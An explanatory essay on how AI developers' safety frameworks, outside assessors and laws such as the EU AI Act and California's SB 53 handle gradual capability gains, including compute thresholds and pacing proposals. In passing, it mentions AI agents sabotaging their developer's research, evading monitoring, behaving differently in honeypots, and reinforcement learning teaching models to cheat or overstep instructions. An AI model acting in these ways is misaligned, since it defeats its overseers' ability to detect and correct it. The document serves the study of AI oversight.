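The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, but a new model prompted that test. Most rules for AI developers also rely on a company finishing or releasing a model to start a check. If models improve in small, regular steps, no single step may seem to justify a serious response, even when the steps add up to a dangerous ability.

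### Model checks and developer reviews

A rule can require a check on each new model or a regular review of the whole developer.

| | Check on each model | Periodic review of a developer |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A release, or a training run above a set size | A date in the calendar |
| What evidence enters | Tests of that model and its safeguards | All important models, including internal ones, plus incidents, monitoring and the pace of research |
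| Who decides | Usually the developer's executives | Usually the same executives, sometimes after an outside review |
| What it misses | Gains that build up over many releases, and models that only staff use | A dangerous model that arrives between reviews |

Suppose each release scores 4 points higher than the last on some scale, and a serious harm becomes possible at 100. A rule that applies when a model beats its predecessor by 5 points will never take effect, and a rule that applies when the pace of progress doubles won't either. A rule that covers every model above 90 will work whether models reach that score gradually or in one leap. A review every six months lets reviewers compare several releases at once, but they still need a fixed level to measure them against.

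Company safety frameworks mostly judge models against fixed thresholds. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says a developer might test whether a model helps with biological weapons by asking novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without it. Because the test compares the model's users with people who have no model, a new model can cross the threshold without being much better than the previous one.

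### Why rule-out tests stopped working

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers have often started with rule-out tests, which use a task that a model would have to be able to do to cause the harm. For instance, a model that cannot finish a short research project cannot replace a research team.

Such a test is useful only while harmless models fail it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and 99% of dangerous models would pass the test. If only 10% of harmless models pass, a failure cuts the chance of danger to about 0.1% and a pass raises it to 52%. Once 95% of harmless models pass, a pass leaves the chance at about 10%. A failure would still be informative, but failures would be rare.

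The change history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, which could miss new risks or be too cautious. It instead required an argument that each model was far enough from the danger levels. That argument still needed evidence, but Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability, so the tests could no longer help rule out the next level of autonomy. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher.

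For Mythos Preview, which was even stronger, Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's daily experience with the model. This was probably better evidence than another round of tests that nearly every model passes, but it is much harder for outsiders to check. METR concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report, which also used a staff survey, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

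### From testing intervals to risk reports

Anthropic's earlier policies tied full assessments to the amount of progress since the last one. The company planned a new assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or three months of improvements made after pretraining. It extended the three months to six in October 2024.

The current policy gives a ninefold increase in effective compute as its example of a normal year. At that rate, fourfold growth takes about seven and a half months, and it would take less than four if progress were twice as fast. With fourfold growth as the trigger, assessments would become more frequent as progress sped up, and several small releases would count together towards the next assessment. For a steady trend, this is a better trigger than the size of any single release.

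But the rule required a reliable estimate of effective compute, and setting a safety margin also requires a forecast of how more compute will affect capabilities. Anthropic's original method included a sixfold buffer between the tested model and the danger level. Anthropic dropped that figure in October 2024 because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It also found that assessments every three months left too little time to improve the tests.

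Since February 2026, Anthropic has published a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of automated research or high-stakes misbehaviour than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes internal models that do fully autonomous research on a large scale, which a check made only at public release would miss.

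Anthropic must produce an extra analysis between reports if it publicly launches a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also do so if it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those models, and it then has 30 days to publish the analysis.

Anthropic does not define "significantly", and the baseline for comparison changes as it publishes analyses of new models. Suppose a gain of 5 points counts as significant and each release gains 4. If Anthropic has published nothing about the first release, the second qualifies with a total gain of 8. If it has analysed the first in a system card, only the latest 4 points count and the second does not qualify. Having some public analysis of each model limits this problem, as does the requirement that the next Risk Report consider them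 all. But accounting for the gradual increase still depends on that report measuring the total gain.

The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide what the company does next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The report needs approval from the board and the trust only if a major part of the case for going ahead is that other developers' models make some of the risk unavoidable. The company must get an outside review when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the automated research threshold. The trust can request a review at other times.

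The reports also use the record of earlier models as evidence about behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August claims that experience with previous models makes severe, undetected misalignment unlikely in the new ones. It also lists a limitation, which is that abilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. This limitation deserves a lot of weight, given how differently GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor behaved in OpenAI's honeypots.

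### Anthropic's threshold for the pace of progress

The automated research threshold is the part of Anthropic's policy that refers most directly to a trend. It covers a model that could replace the company's researchers at up to five times their cost, and also a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in substantial part to automation.

Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' normal progress in one year. In its example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so at double the pace it would grow 81-fold. The company must compare the new pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations. These comparisons help Anthropic avoid mistaking one lucky model for a new trend, but they require a good estimate of how fast it would have moved without AI.

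In July 2026 Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI was greatly speeding up research but other factors slowed it down so much that the overall pace stayed constant or fell. The threshold also requires that the continuing trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration, because Anthropic wants to detect the start of a self-reinforcing process. A constant pace therefore cannot trigger this part of the rule, however capable the models become. Anthropic would have to rely on the part about replacing researchers, or on its separate thresholds for weapons and misaligned systems.

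*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents in which Anthropic reached different conclusions from one model and from its trend. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, the company announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

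These statements are compatible, since the policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling it observes or expects. Forecasts are useful because benchmark scores reflect past research. In its first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before. If Anthropic had waited for proof of the doubling from Mythos 5.2 or its successor, it would probably have recognised the acceleration late again.

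The drawback is that outsiders cannot examine the forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Even the past data left it unclear whether the company had crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not done so by mid-July, though METR considered it plausible that it had. Cotra read METR's later assessment as evidence that the company had crossed the threshold by November.

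Crossing the threshold does not stop development either. Anthropic plans to record and analyse all critical development activity, strengthen its security, test its models more thoroughly for misalignment and publish externally reviewed reports. It treats the stricter measures in its policy as recommendations for the whole industry and does not promise to follow them if other developers don't. It would delay development if it had clear evidence that it held a significant lead, or if every competitor near the threshold had strong safety measures that Anthropic had not yet matched.

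Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle and criticises Anthropic for breaking promises that people had relied on. GovAI, a research organisation, thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not honour. But a flexible policy, even an honest one, gives outsiders little basis for predicting what Anthropic will do when a trend looks dangerous. Anthropic may also do more than its policy requires. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up.

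### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A group of internal safety advisers reviews the evidence on each covered model and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leadership decides and a board committee oversees the process. Most thresholds describe what one model can do. OpenAI can also leave a margin for uncertainty, as it did in July 2025 when it treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached the High level in biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

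OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes a test of pace. A model reaches the level if it produces a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. The fixed baseline is an advantage because a steady pace five times that of 2024 would count even if it never rose further, while under Anthropic's rule it might not.

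But a fivefold multiple is very high. Greenblatt estimated the doubling time in 2024 at about 185 days, and METR's figure for November 2026 is about 110, so progress is roughly 1.7 times as fast as in 2024. A fivefold pace would mean a doubling every 37 days. If OpenAI waited four months to be sure that the pace would last, the time horizon would grow more than ninefold. The framework's other route to the Critical level, a superhuman research agent, could give an earlier warning.

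Google DeepMind builds a forecast into its checks on single models. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels and places alert thresholds below them. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. The model had not reached the critical level, but Google thought that revisions over the next few months might reach it. An alert threshold catches steady progress as reliably as a sudden jump, provided that the gap between the two levels is wide enough to give the company time to prepare.

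Google also has a level for AI that has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates, which is why the Gemini 4 Argon safety report includes a study of research speed. As with Anthropic's doubling rule, steady progress at the historical rate would not reach this level.

### METR's assessments of whole companies

METR used to assess new models one by one. For example, it received access to GPT-5 four weeks before the launch and considered whether small further improvements to the model could also create risks. That gave its conclusion a safety margin, but only as long as OpenAI's later changes were small. METR also noted that several important threats can arise before a company releases a model to the public. For instance, an AI agent could sabotage its developer's research without any outside users.

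In its November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) announced that it would regularly assess each company "as an entity" and planned to combine the assessments into a public judgement about the whole industry. It wanted to find out whether frontier developers together posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of AI, which would be hard to determine from a series of reports on separate models.

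METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying incidents inside a company, whether training could hide signs of worse misalignment, whether internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI automation is speeding up capability growth. Only the last is mainly about the trend, and none depends on a release date.

METR ran its first exercise in February and March 2026 and another from August to October. In the five months between exercises, the frontier time horizon can grow about 2.6-fold at the November doubling rate. Periodic reviews therefore need a way to respond to models released between them.

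Outside assessments also depend on the company's cooperation. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's assessment. An outside team with access to the whole company can see a trend that no single release reveals, but it cannot make the company act on what it finds. Readers must also largely trust the team's judgement.

### Proposals to pace development

By late 2026, the leading companies were discussing limits on development as well as on release. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers create AI above a specified level of capability. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that, in its October roadmap, Anthropic recognised a gap in existing policies, which restrict dangerous releases but might also need to address the speed of research.

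Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for a common limit based on pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) and other measurements. Each company would agree not to cross it until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone was a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow.

According to the proposal quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expected new transformative abilities when loss reached about 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what they would be. OpenAI's best internal model was at 0.732 in November. At the rate of improvement measured in 2026, loss would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the earlier, slower rate, reaching 0.70 would have taken almost a year and a half.

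A limit of this kind covers a steady trend, because loss can cross it in many small steps or in one large one. It also applies before anyone knows which dangerous tasks the model can do. That is useful if abilities appear unexpectedly, but it means nobody can show that danger begins at a particular limit. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki acknowledged that such a limit is far removed from practical tests, that companies are difficult to compare, and that loss has an unknown floor.

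Davidmanheim's objection concerns the comparison between companies. Loss is an average per token, and Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. A company that divides the passage into 100 tokens would get a loss of 0.9, while one that divides it into 150 would get 0.6. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this part of the problem. Each company also tests on its own private code, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily create a shared test set.

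Kaplan saw three drawbacks in a limit based on loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them:

- Loss does not register gains from reinforcement learning, as the scores of o3 and GPT-4.5 showed.
- Developers can change the number through their training choices or the format of the test.
- A limit would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Kaplan warned that the shift to reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path". This is plausible, because training that rewards results can teach a model to cheat or overstep its instructions. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that Kaplan is also concerned that companies could spend the time under a limit finding better ways to train models.

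Larsen and colleagues call these stored-up improvements an overhang. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, a company could quickly recover much of the lost progress. Its next model might land far above the public trend line even though research had never sped up. As an extreme example of gaming, they also describe a capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. Auditors would easily notice this trick but might miss subtler ones.

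Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had the same perplexity, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the open frontier, with an interval of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a limit could at most roughly halve the pace. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would then double about every seven months, as it did on METR's original trend. Ivanov was unsure whether the result would apply to those companies, and companies under a limit would probably invest more in other kinds of training than the open models' developers had.

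Larsen and colleagues still supported the proposal. They thought even a temporary delay could be worth more than the faster growth that might follow, and that developers could improve the standard over time. But they wanted a reasonable third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki's essay did not specify. They also wanted limits on research into better pretraining methods.

Kaplan proposed using several measures together, which oaoage describes as covering overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This combination would be harder to satisfy by changing one number. A steady trend would eventually cross a fixed limit on capability or on evading monitoring, but a measure of research speed might stay flat throughout.

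Anthropic had also suggested measures that do not depend on any model's score. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company with access similar to its own risk staff's. They could watch the figures continuously, which would reduce the delay between METR's separate exercises.

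*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for turning such ideas into law. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Keeping the speed limit separate from pacing makes sense, because AI could become dangerous even if its development did not accelerate.

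No outside body enforces the voluntary versions. In a 30 November essay, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The Rupture Brief points out that they named no outside verifier or government overseer. A company under commercial pressure could decide for itself that it had met the milestone for continuing.

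### Legal duties and compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. These duties apply to every model in the category, whether or not it improves on the previous model, so they also cover releases that only continue a steady trend.

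The code of practice that accompanies the Act, which companies can sign to help show compliance, adds some trend-based review. Signatories estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. They also generally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, even if they haven't released a new one. Of the legal rules in this area, these come closest to requiring companies to forecast their trend.

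California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and review it every year. They must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach.

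According to Kaplan's disclosure, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less compute than California's threshold. If the state counts operations the same way, Anthropic did not have to publish transparency reports for those models. It would still have company-wide duties if it had trained any model above the threshold, and it publishes system cards anyway. But the threshold has a weakness, because a developer could release increasingly capable models for some time without any of them counting as frontier models under the law.

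Better algorithms will widen this gap. Anthropic's illustration of normal progress includes a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^25 in a little over two years, which is below even the European threshold. A fixed compute threshold works as a first filter because it is easy to check before anyone has tested the model. But to keep covering the same capabilities, lawmakers would have to lower it regularly or add a measure of capability.

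The federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 sets a narrower test for blocking a model. The government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

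A high standard of proof protects developers from losing a product over one ambiguous result, and the government could still meet it if a model had demonstrably broken into well-defended systems. The standard is poorly suited to risk that builds up gradually. If each of ten releases raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point, the total increase would be five points, but the government would struggle to prove that any one release made a catastrophe imminent.
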